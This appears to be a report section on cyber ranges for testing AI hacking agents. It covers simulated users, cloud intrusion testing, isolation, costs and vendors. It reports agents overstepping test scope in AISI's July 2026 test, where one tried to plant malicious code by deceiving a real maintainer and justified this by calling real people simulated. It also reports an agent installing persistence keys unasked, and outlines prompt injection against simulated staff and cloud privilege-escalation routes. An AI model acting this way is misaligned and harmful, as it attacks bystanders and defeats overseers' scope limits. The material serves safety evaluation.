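GHOSTS has gradually let its simulated users make more of their own decisions. An early addition used machine learning to recommend what they should browse. CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework*, which describes version 9, says that language models now let them reason, chat and write content, and that their beliefs change with experience. Each simulated person starts with more than 100 details, including a career, finances and family members, according to CMU SEI's *GHOSTS ANIMATOR Overview*. A companion tool, Ranger, takes plain-language instructions, directs the simulated users, and produces email, news and social media posts. CMU SEI's *Meet Ranger* says Ranger can run on open-weight models without a cloud service, so it could work inside an isolated range.

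A language model can simulate a user by writing a script in advance or by choosing actions as events unfold. *Simulating Web User Behavior Using LLM-Driven Browser Automation* (2025), a master's thesis, takes the first approach. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scripted the actions of an operator at an alarm centre, and a separate program carried them out in a browser. Security experts who compared them with human actions found them convincingly human. An evaluator can rerun the same script, but the simulated operator won't respond to an intruder's unexpected actions.

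*Chimera* (2025) has language-model agents play each member of an organisation to produce labelled records of normal work and insider attacks. Agents like these can answer a colleague's question or react when a server stops working. However, their behaviour varies between attempts, and running a model for every employee adds cost.

Keeping a simulated person consistent is difficult. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gave models a profile containing a particular trait and checked whether their actions showed it, without telling them which trait was being tested. The best of 20 model configurations passed up to 84.7 per cent of the time, but pass rates were only 37.9 to 64.3 per cent when the trait had to show in all four settings (a survey, a chat, websites and desktop software). In a range, a simulated employee might seem cautious in emails and then open every attachment. An intruder reading the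 mailbox could find that suspicious, though real people are inconsistent too.

Language models can also generate the files on a simulated network. *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* describes using them to avoid existing datasets that participants might recognise. This matters even more with an AI attacker, which may have been trained on well-known public datasets. However, if one model writes everyone's documents, the simulated employees may all use the same phrases.

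Using a live model to simulate employees also creates a weakness that human employees wouldn't have. An agent could send a simulated accountant a message that the underlying model follows as an instruction, and get a password that a real accountant wouldn't give out. Evaluators would have to check for this before counting the intrusion as a success.

### Does simulated activity change an AI attacker's results?

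No published experiment appears to have run the same AI attacker on the same network with and without simulated users. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared an AI attacker's results with and without AI defenders. Nyberg and colleagues put simulated staff on the Crate network, but to test automated defenders against a conventional attack program. The staff exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites. Occasionally, a simulated administrator ran commands on other machines with remote-control tools that intruders also use. A defender could mistake this harmless activity for an attack, but the experiment doesn't show how an AI agent would take advantage of it.

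An experiment on AI attackers would need to separate what users leave behind from what they do during the attack. It could use three versions of one network:

| Version | What the agent finds |
|---|---|
| Quiet | The systems and the clues needed to reach the goal, but no other trace of staff |
| Traces only | The same, plus files, histories and logs from two weeks of simulated work |
| Live users | The same traces, with the simulated staff still logged in and working |

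Every version has to include the essential clues, such as the handover note in the four-host example, or the quiet version would be impossible to solve. Comparing the first two versions would show whether the extra material helps the agent or wastes its budget, and comparing the last two would show the effect of live logins and interruptions. The evaluator would also run each version with and without a monitor that can block the agent. If live users helped the agent only when the monitor was on, it would probably be because their activity hid the agent's.

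The agent, its budget and the starting snapshot would stay the same, while the staff would follow a new random schedule in each attempt. The evaluator would need about 90 attempts in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50 to 30 per cent. Six conditions would take 540 attempts and cost about $91,000, based on the $168 median for a successful run on Zero Energy, a range with no real users. Comparing only the quiet and live versions, without a monitor, would take 180 attempts and cost about $30,000.

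## What do ranges miss without cloud and identity services?

Real employees spend much of their day using other companies' computers, while the simulated employees in most ranges work on machines that the evaluator controls. A real employee may read email on Microsoft's servers, keep customer records in software their employer rents over the internet, and sign in to all of it through one central service. Zero Energy had none of these services because it ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, an arrangement that AISI, quoted by Zorz, calls "unusual today". SpecterOps, which helped to build Zero Energy, mentions cloud intrusions only when describing its training ranges for people.

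### How an intrusion in the cloud differs

Cloud platforms are computers that providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out over the internet. The Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) defines the cloud as an arrangement in which customers specify tasks and the provider carries them out. Customers specify these tasks through the control plane, the part of the platform that creates and deletes servers, sets permissions and manages storage. Anyone with enough permissions there can copy a server's disk or run commands on every server without logging in to any of them.

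An identity provider checks who a user is and confirms that identity to other programs. After a successful login, it issues an access token, a string of characters that lets its holder use certain services, usually for a limited time. Most services that receive a valid token don't require a password, so a thief who copies the token can act as the user until it expires. Programs also have accounts and tokens.

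Suppose the four-host firm moves its website and documents to a cloud platform. An intrusion could then go like this:

| What the agent needs | On the firm's own machines | On the cloud platform |
|---|---|---|
| A way in | A flaw in the forgotten page | The same flaw |
| A credential | A password in a settings file | A token that the platform gives the web server |
| More rights | A mistake in the server's configuration | An account that can change its own permissions |
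| The documents | A connection through the firewall to the file server | A request to the platform's storage service |
| Full control | The domain controller | Administrator's rights over the firm's cloud account |

In the cloud version, the agent never takes over a second machine. It still has a lot to track, mainly what each account can do and which accounts can change the permissions of others. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) points out that modern services chain authorisations across several providers, creating routes to greater privileges that exist only in the system as a whole. Someone who checks each account separately could miss them.

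Some intrusions don't involve breaking into a machine. In one scenario in *LEGION*, an employee approves a malicious app, which reads the employee's mail and files and then adds its own credential so it can regain access later. In another, an attacker uses stolen administrator credentials to export mail, documents and chats in bulk from cloud software. A real intrusion can also cross between the office network and the cloud. An example in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), another test for AI investigators, links an alert about a domain controller to alerts about suspicious cloud administration.

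### Why a range can't copy these services

An evaluator can run a real domain controller by installing Windows Server on a virtual machine, but can't install Microsoft's cloud identity provider or Amazon's control plane, because the companies don't distribute that software. A faithful test therefore needs an account on the live service, under the provider's terms.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers attack their own resources on listed services without prior approval, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting*. But customers may not test the underlying AWS services or any infrastructure outside their account, according to guidance on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site. AWS's *Load and penetration testing* also rules out customer penetration tests of Connect Customer, its call-centre service, because of the risk of damage.

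These rules matter most for the strongest agents. Agents on Fudan University's test networks found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, and this counted as a discovery. An agent that looked for such a flaw in a provider's login service would be attacking a real company with many other customers, so the evaluator would have to stop it and would not learn whether the attack would have worked.

Providers also limit how many requests an account can make and how many servers it can start. If 20 attempts share one account, they can slow each other down, so they are no longer independent. Giving each attempt its own account fixes this but doesn't prevent large bills. An agent that gains administrator rights can start expensive servers, and the charges may not show up until hours later.

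A cloud or identity provider can change its service at any time, and the evaluator can't take a snapshot of the provider's side. If a default setting becomes stricter between March and June, a model tested in June may fail on a route that was open in March. Rerunning an older model would help to reveal such a change, as it would on an ageing range.

Resets are slow because a script has to delete everything in the account and build it again. Some items can't be deleted immediately. AWS, for example, keeps an encryption key for at least seven days after the customer asks to delete it. The script also has to search for anything the agent created, such as a new user account, because the builder's list won't include it. Permission changes take time to spread through the provider's systems, so an agent that starts too soon after a reset may briefly have the wrong permissions.

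### Test tenants, imitations and CloudGoat

A tenant is one customer's separate area of a cloud service. An evaluator can rent one, fill it with invented staff and data, and let the agent attack it. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) shows that controlled experiments are possible in a real account. It used a dedicated AWS account to produce 534 validated observations in 13 families of scenarios, including accounts that widen their own rights and policy changes that expose stored data. But the paper is about scoring the risk of permission changes, and most of its scenarios centre on one kind of change, which is much easier to undo than a complete intrusion.

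A local imitation is a program on the evaluator's own machines that accepts the same commands as a cloud service and gives similar replies. SimSpace, a company that sells ranges, says it can simulate AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure, as well as subscription software such as Slack and Office 365. An evaluator can save, copy and isolate an imitation, and no provider's testing rules apply. But the imitation lacks the original's undiscovered flaws, and if its author simplified the permission rules, an agent could succeed with a request that the real service would reject.

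CloudGoat, a free tool from the security company Rhino Security Labs, plants security weaknesses in a real AWS account. A script creates each scenario and removes it afterwards. The weaknesses are based on ones the company's researchers have seen in practice, according to its *Introduction to CloudGoat 2*. Many scenarios have more than one route to the goal, according to Rhino Security Labs' *CloudGoat*. Because CloudGoat runs on AWS, the agent gets real replies from the control plane, but the evaluator has to follow AWS's rules, pay its bills and adapt to its changes. The planted weaknesses are public, like GOAD's, so a model may have been trained on them.

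Tenable's *CNAPPgoat* describes a similar tool that works on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. It aims to cover as many individual misconfigurations as possible, and it presents CloudGoat as a way to illustrate attack paths. CNAPPgoat is therefore better for testing which misconfigurations an agent can recognise than for testing a complete intrusion. Evaluators with little money could do most of their development on an imitation tenant and use the real one only for the final attempts.

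### AISI's test of its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week project that tested models on a copy of AISI's own research platform, which runs on AWS. Using this copy, called a staging environment, meant AISI didn't have to invent a company. It had the same defences as the live platform but was separate from it and contained no real data. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to gain more rights, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials.

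The teams tested the platform in three ways: a coding agent reviewed its source code, an autonomous agent probed the running system, and a security researcher directed a model and approved each action. The autonomous agent and the researcher-led approach both found the same unexpected mistake in how the platform isolated its users. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. One model found the attack using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 worth.

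AISI's engineers found the route understandable but unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Nobody had planted it, so finding it is stronger evidence of skill than solving a prepared scenario. But AISI doesn't report how many attempts each model made or how many of them found the route, so we can't calculate a success rate. The £150 also excludes the staff time spent setting up the test and checking the results.

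Of the three methods, source-code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical", but it also took the most labour because only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports. Many of the reported problems were less serious than the model claimed or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and some were already blocked by other parts of the code. In some cases a second model filtered the reports before engineers checked them.

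In the same study, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI doesn't say whether those alerts would have come early enough for someone to stop the five-step attack.

### Other tests of agents in the cloud

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an agent system called Zealot and ran it in an isolated Google Cloud environment with planted weaknesses. A supervising agent directed three specialist agents, one each for networks, web applications and cloud services. The researchers told Zealot only that it was on a cloud server and had to copy sensitive data out of BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets.

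Zealot found a web application on a connected network and got it to reveal an access token. The token's account could list the datasets but not open the one labelled "production". Zealot exported the data to a new storage area, found that it couldn't read that either, and gave itself permission. It reached its objective mostly by changing what an account could do, which a range without a control plane can't test.

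However, Zealot's network specialist kept pursuing irrelevant addresses, and people sometimes had to intervene when it got stuck in a loop. Zealot also took steps nobody had asked for, such as installing its own login keys on a machine so that it could return. Unit 42, which sells cloud security products, concludes that AI-driven cloud attacks have "reached functional maturity", but it gives no success rate and doesn't name the models. The test shows that such an attack is possible under favourable conditions, but not how often it would work.

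Wiz, another cloud security company, describes a broader comparison in *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*. It has 257 challenges, some involving mistakes on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes. But Wiz says 176 of them test detection of known flaws in source code, so at most 81 can be cloud tasks. Wiz ran 25 combinations of agent software and model, and found that the same model's performance could change dramatically with the software around it. No combination was best in every category.

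Wiz gives each combination three tries and counts the best one. An agent with a 30 per cent chance of success per try would solve a challenge about 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³), provided the tries are independent. A defender might notice the failed tries, so this score overestimates a real intruder's chances. The cloud challenges also end with a flag. Wiz acknowledges in *AI Agents vs Humans*, which covers a separate test of web hacking, that clearly defined end points suit AI's strengths.

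### Do ranges overstate or understate the danger?

Ranges without cloud services can understate the danger because they lack routes that real attackers use. Suppose an agent has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a company's data through its office network and a 40 per cent chance through its cloud accounts. If the two chances are independent and the agent can try both, it succeeds 58 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), but a range with only the office network would show 30 per cent. The difference would be smaller if both attempts had to share one token budget.

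Unit 42 also argues that cloud platforms are especially well suited to AI agents because every action has an equivalent command, the platform can list its own resources and permissions, and an agent with valid credentials looks like a legitimate user. Recent incidents lend this some support. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) covers an investigation by the security company Sygnia into a lone attacker who used AI to complete in 72 hours an intrusion that would otherwise have taken weeks. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that tried fake cloud credentials on an Amazon decoy within ten seconds and then began mapping storage and user accounts. Because the target was a decoy, the incident shows how fast the agent worked but not whether it could have taken over a real account.

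The opposite argument is that a range can overstate the danger because its final objective is more valuable than it would be at a real company. If a firm keeps its email and documents in the cloud, an intruder who controls its domain controller may still have to get past a separate login. The cloud provider also keeps the underlying software up to date, which removes many of the neglected servers that intruders rely on. AISI says that Zero Energy lacked cloud-based security tools, which most organisations use.

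A real case illustrates how much defences matter. *Autonomous AI Agent Spent Two Weeks Attacking Perplexity to Steal Cloud Credentials* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI search company Perplexity blocked every attempt by an autonomous agent, although the same attacker appears to have breached two other companies. Nobody knows how many other targets the attacker tried, so a success rate can't be calculated from this case.

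The evidence better supports the view that ranges understate what agents can do, since AISI's models found a route that nobody had planted through a defended cloud platform, at little cost. But taking over an office network may overstate what an intruder would gain at a firm that keeps little there. None of the tests described here required an agent to start on an office computer and work its way into the cloud. An evaluator could test this by connecting an emulated office network to a real cloud tenant set up for testing, then running the same agent twice, once with the target documents on a local file server and once with them in the tenant. Comparing the results would show how much the move to the cloud helps or hinders the agent.

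## How are ranges kept separate from real systems?

An agent that attacks a rented cloud tenant is working on a real company's servers. Even with an ordinary range, one wrong network setting could connect the agent to the internet. Since the agent's task is to break into other computers, the evaluator has to control which computers it can reach and what happens if it reaches others.

### Layers of separation

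A range has one boundary with the evaluator's other systems and another with the internet. The boundary with the evaluator's systems usually depends on virtual machines, which the hypervisor connects to each other but not to the office network. The evaluator can block internet access completely, leave it open or filter it. A filter usually sends every request through a single server that checks it against a list of permitted sites. If a permitted site lets visitors publish as well as download, the filter also has to tell the two apart.

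An evaluator can also leave the second boundary open by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which its models got into real organisations' systems during tests that an outside partner had wrongly connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reports that a similar mistake at Irregular let a model break into a real website whose address matched the name of the test's fictional target.

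In all these tests, the evaluators had told the models that they had no internet access, which made it easier for the models to mistake a real site for part of the exercise. A program could check for internet access before each run by trying to reach several outside addresses from the agent's machine. Builders can also give fictional targets names ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

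Limited credentials reduce the damage if an agent escapes the range. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It also advises evaluators to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access.

A written scope lists the systems that the agent may attack. The agent receives it as instructions, and the evaluator uses it to judge what the agent did. But the agent may misread or ignore the scope, so the Australian guidance cautions against relying only on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards.

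Live monitoring means checking the agent's commands and network traffic during the run, so that a person or program can step in. Searching the logs afterwards is much less useful. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant set. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

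Operators need a way to stop a run, and the Australian guidance tells them to test it beforehand. They have to halt the agent, disconnect its machines and revoke its credentials, while keeping the disks and logs as evidence. Stopping the run doesn't remove anything the agent has already put on the internet.

### Why evaluators allow internet access

Real attackers can download tools, read documentation and look up recently discovered flaws. An agent without internet access can't, so it may fail because it lacks a tool that a real attacker could quickly download. The evaluator can install tools in advance, but the choice of tools may hint at the intended route, and omitting a tool may block a route that would have worked.

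AISI used to allow internet access in its cyber tests for this reason. It judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Open internet access can also make the results harder to interpret. An agent may look up the solution, and one attempt can affect the next. In AISI's July 2026 test, agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left on the public internet, so those attempts were not independent. Restoring the range from a snapshot doesn't remove such material.

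### AISI's incident of July 2026

The test compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

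Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious were part of an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
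| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Counting runs shows how widespread the behaviour was better than counting actions does, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. These are rough estimates of how often either model would do so again, because some agents built on what others had left online.

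AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitor designed to track the test as it ran.

AISI stressed that no agent had escaped from the test environment or tried to attack the institute's own systems. The environment was deliberately open to the internet. AISI acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding, and that alert people, rather than a technical safeguard, had stopped them.

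Part of the problem was a mistake in the instructions, which in some runs led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions they needed. A range that can't be solved as intended may therefore be dangerous as well as useless for measuring ability.

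OpenAI said that AISI considered GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and were not needed for the task. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. OpenAI concluded from both this case and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that protections have to improve as models do.

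### Why did Mythos 5 act as it did?

During the July test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as invented characters. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation without an internet connection to find out whether that belief explained the model's behaviour. They started just before the model submitted the malicious code, using the agent software's summary of its earlier work. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

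In one version, the model continued the task while another program generated realistic fake replies to its commands. In the other, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

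The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction clearly helped, but a written scope that fails 12 per cent of the time can't be the main protection. Every sample began when the model was about to attack, so the 12 per cent isn't a failure rate for whole runs. Evaluators also usually put the scope in the original prompt, not in a summary.

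Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it wrongly concluded its plan was acceptable instead of weighing the evidence. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though a human who used such an assistant would have the same file.

Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attempts that included an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than the other models. Six of the seven models, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between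 the models' answers and actions was clear in just three models.

Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked, possibly in part because it was more likely to suspect that it was being tested. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. In a separate test in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

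An unavoidable weakness of these experiments is that a model that decided the maintainer was simulated was right, so its behaviour might not carry over to a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because in July a model claimed that real people were simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) presents the company's own analysis, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is due to receive the transcripts for further review.

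Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions seem justified. A monitor that compares the destination of each connection with the written scope doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

### Safer tests and missing resources

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced that it could resume most of its testing after tightening controls on internet access, adding monitoring during each run, and reviewing how it designs tests and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI had already said that it would no longer allow internet access by default and would check that each task can be solved by the intended route. When it published the inquiry into Mythos 5, AISI (2026) said that test environments must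 prevent harm even when a model misbehaves.

Tighter isolation makes a test safer, but it takes away resources that a real attacker would have. This makes an agent's failures harder to interpret than its successes. If an agent takes over a network without internet access, an attacker using the same model could probably take over a similar network. An agent that fails may have lacked only a tool or information that anyone could find online.

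Instead of an open internet connection, evaluators can give the agent local copies of software libraries, manuals and databases of known flaws to search freely. Fixing the date of the copies also gives every attempt the same information. The collection will always have gaps, but evaluators can log what agents look for and add missing items before the next round. They could estimate how much the collection matters by running the same model with and without it.

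People and outside organisations are harder to simulate. Some ranges include an imitation internet with its own websites and email, and Järviniemi's group used a program to invent replies. Such a program helps researchers study whether an agent would attack a bystander but, like scripted users, it gives little evidence of how often the attack would succeed against real people.

Live monitoring can also change the score. If AISI had stopped each of Mythos 5's runs at the first unsanctioned action, only 34 of the 43 would have reached their normal end. Counting the stopped runs as failures would make the model look less capable, but excluding them could bias the result if the model tends to take unsanctioned actions when it is stuck. An evaluator could instead block the unsanctioned action, tell the agent that it is out of scope and let the run continue, provided the block is reliable.

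Irregular, another evaluator, has also paused the affected tests, added safeguards and is writing a paper on how to contain cyber tests safely, according to OpenAI. The problem continued after the summer. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in tests involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the research group's real website and impersonated its staff, but did not access any private data.

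## What do ranges cost, and who supplies them?

The costs of a range include building and hosting the network, licensing its software, paying for the model, live monitoring, checking what the model did and keeping everything up to date. AISI has published the construction time and the typical cost of model use for Zero Energy. These figures, with estimates for the other costs, are enough for a rough budget.

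### Building the range

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest successful attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model use. Some news coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares passing a test with building it.

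The cost of the work depends on how many people did it. Three engineers at $15,000 a month each, including overheads, would cost $225,000 over five months, and one would cost $75,000. The team sizes and the pay are assumptions, not AISI's figures.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests probably need active defenders now that agents have outgrown simpler settings. They warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. If the defenders are people, the evaluator has to pay them for every attempt.

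Licences may cost nothing at first if the evaluator uses trial copies of Windows, as GOAD does. A range that outlasts the trial or includes commercial security products needs paid licences, possibly for every copy of the network.

### Paying for the model

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. A hacking agent uses many tokens because its software resends the record of its work to the model at every step. Most of that record is the same each time, so the company can cache the repeated part and charge less for it. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a price comparison, lists prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output.

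Assume that the $168 median run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. The average price would then be about $2.30 per million, less than a third of the price of new input. This invented mix shows how that could happen:

| Kind of text | Million tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 66.0 | $0.40 | $26 |
| New input | 4.5 | $8 | $36 |
| Output | 2.6 | $40 | $104 |
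| Total | 73.1 | | $166 |

Without the discount for cached text, the same run would cost about $668.

GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two models that solved the range, had a median cost of $429. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists its prices as $10 for new input and $50 for output, with 90 per cent off cached input. At those prices, the mix in the table would cost about $241. Most of the cost gap between the models therefore probably comes from the extra work GPT-6 Astra did, as its runs were nearly three times as long.

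Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much cheaper to run on ranges, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A failed attempt can cost more than a successful one with the same model, because the agent may keep going until its budget runs out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses results from The Last Ones in which each model had five attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. At $2.30 per million tokens, five full-length attempts would cost $1,150.

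AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or tokens. An evaluator has to decide how much to spend on a failing model before concluding that it can't do the task.

### A budget for Zero Energy

Multiplying the medians by the number of completed attempts gives a rough total for each model. A range-hour is one copy of the range running for one hour.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
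|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 12 | 11 |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median model cost | $168 | $429 |
| Estimated range-hours | 185 | 469 |
| Estimated model cost | $2,000 | $4,700 |

On the same assumption about tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts would use about 877 million. These totals are approximate because a few long attempts can raise the total without changing the median. For example, three attempts of 5, 15 and 40 hours take 60 hours in total, but multiplying their median by three gives 45.

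On a single copy of the range, 185 range-hours would take almost eight days. Running several copies at once is faster, but the evaluator needs machines for all of them. Suppose that a dedicated server holds one copy and costs $1,000 for a minimum of one month (an assumed price), and that every attempt lasts exactly the median time:

| Copies | Hosting for a month | 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra | 11 attempts, GPT-6 Astra |
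|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 7.7 days | 19.5 days |
| 2 | $2,000 | 3.9 days | 10.7 days |
| 4 | $4,000 | 1.9 days | 5.3 days |
| 12 | $12,000 | 0.6 days | 1.8 days |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin. Those four days contain at most 96 hours, so AISI probably ran at least two copies at once. Even with 12 copies, the test would last as long as its slowest attempt.

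If the evaluator can rent servers by the hour, extra copies cost little, because 185 range-hours cost about the same whether the copies run together or one after another. Extra copies can also save money on monitoring. At the same rate of pay, about $94 an hour, one person on duty for 185 hours would cost about $17,000, but only about $1,400 if that person could watch all 12 copies together.

Checking the transcripts also takes time. The invented mix above contains about seven million tokens of new input and output, or roughly five million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 350 hours to read one attempt, so evaluators have to use programs to pick out the parts worth reading. Having GPT-6.2 Astra read all the new text once would cost about $57 per attempt. Paying an engineer for a day to follow up on what it found would add $750.

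Here is the whole budget for a new range and 12 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra, leaving out licences, which vary too much to guess:

| Cost | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Design and building | Three engineers for five months | $225,000 |
| Hosting | Four servers for a month | $4,000 |
| Live monitoring | One person on duty for 46 hours | $4,300 |
| Model use | 12 times the published median | $2,000 |
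| Checking transcripts | A model reads everything and an engineer spends a day on each attempt | $9,700 |
| Upkeep | One engineer for a month afterwards | $15,000 |
| Total | | $260,000 |

Model use makes up less than 1 per cent of this total. If one engineer had built the range alone, the share would still be only about 2 per cent. Model use takes a larger share when the range is cheap, like a Pro Lab, or when the evaluator needs many attempts. On this range, spending on model use would match the $225,000 construction cost after about 1,340 attempts.

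Upkeep is the least certain cost, because nobody knows how long a range will stay hard enough to be useful. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". Spread over 23 completed attempts, construction would cost about $9,800 per attempt, nearly 60 times the median model cost with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI plans to test other developers' models on the range, which will lower the cost per attempt. It also plans a version with two separate starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold, which will take more work.

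Other tests have also become outdated quickly. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). Armadin sells AI-driven attack testing, so it has a reason to call the public tests inadequate, but AISI's experience also suggests that they are.

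### Who sells ranges and tests?

SpecterOps sells the most direct substitute for building a range in-house. It offers ready-made scenarios and builds others to order. It also hosts the ranges under a service agreement and offers expert analysis of the results, including comparisons with how often people complete the same scenario. Its best-documented customer is AISI, for both earlier ranges and Zero Energy.

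Irregular both designs and runs the tests. Its assessment of GPT-6 Astra included FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and what Irregular calls atomic challenges, which are narrower tasks in attacking networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and avoiding detection. The model solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once. A developer that uses Irregular gets results and an interpretation of them without having to operate a range.

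SimSpace, CYBER RANGES, Estonia's CybExer and the American company Cloud Range sell ranges mainly for training and exercises. These ranges already include large networks, simulated staff and tools for resetting everything. An evaluator who buys one still has to connect an agent, decide what counts as success and check that the scenario doesn't give the attacker too much help. The study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues is weak evidence that independent evaluators would choose CYBER RANGES, because some of its co-authors worked there.

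Training platforms such as Hack The Box sell cheap access to networks that many other customers also use. Consultancies can instead build a network, run the models on it and publish their conclusions without giving anyone else access to the test. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that works for defence and civil agencies, did this to rank AI models.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index on 2 September with results for nine American and nine Chinese models. The index is the average of a model's scores for vulnerability research and for carrying out an intrusion.

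For the vulnerability score, each model searched compiled software for flaws without seeing the source code. The targets were a small program with a planted flaw and a large software library with a real, previously unknown flaw.

For the intrusion score, each model attacked a Windows network managed with Active Directory. Booz Allen divided the intrusion into seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and control of the domain. Models that got further scored higher. Booz Allen tested each model with and without a stolen employee credential, and repeated both versions to allow for variation between runs. Each model typed its own commands on an attacking machine, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. To confirm how far a model got, Booz Allen compared its transcript with network traffic, security logs and data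 from intrusion-detection sensors.

| Rank | Model | Vulnerability score | Intrusion score | Furthest stage | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | Control of the domain | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | Control of the domain | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | Lateral movement | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | Control of the domain | 38 |
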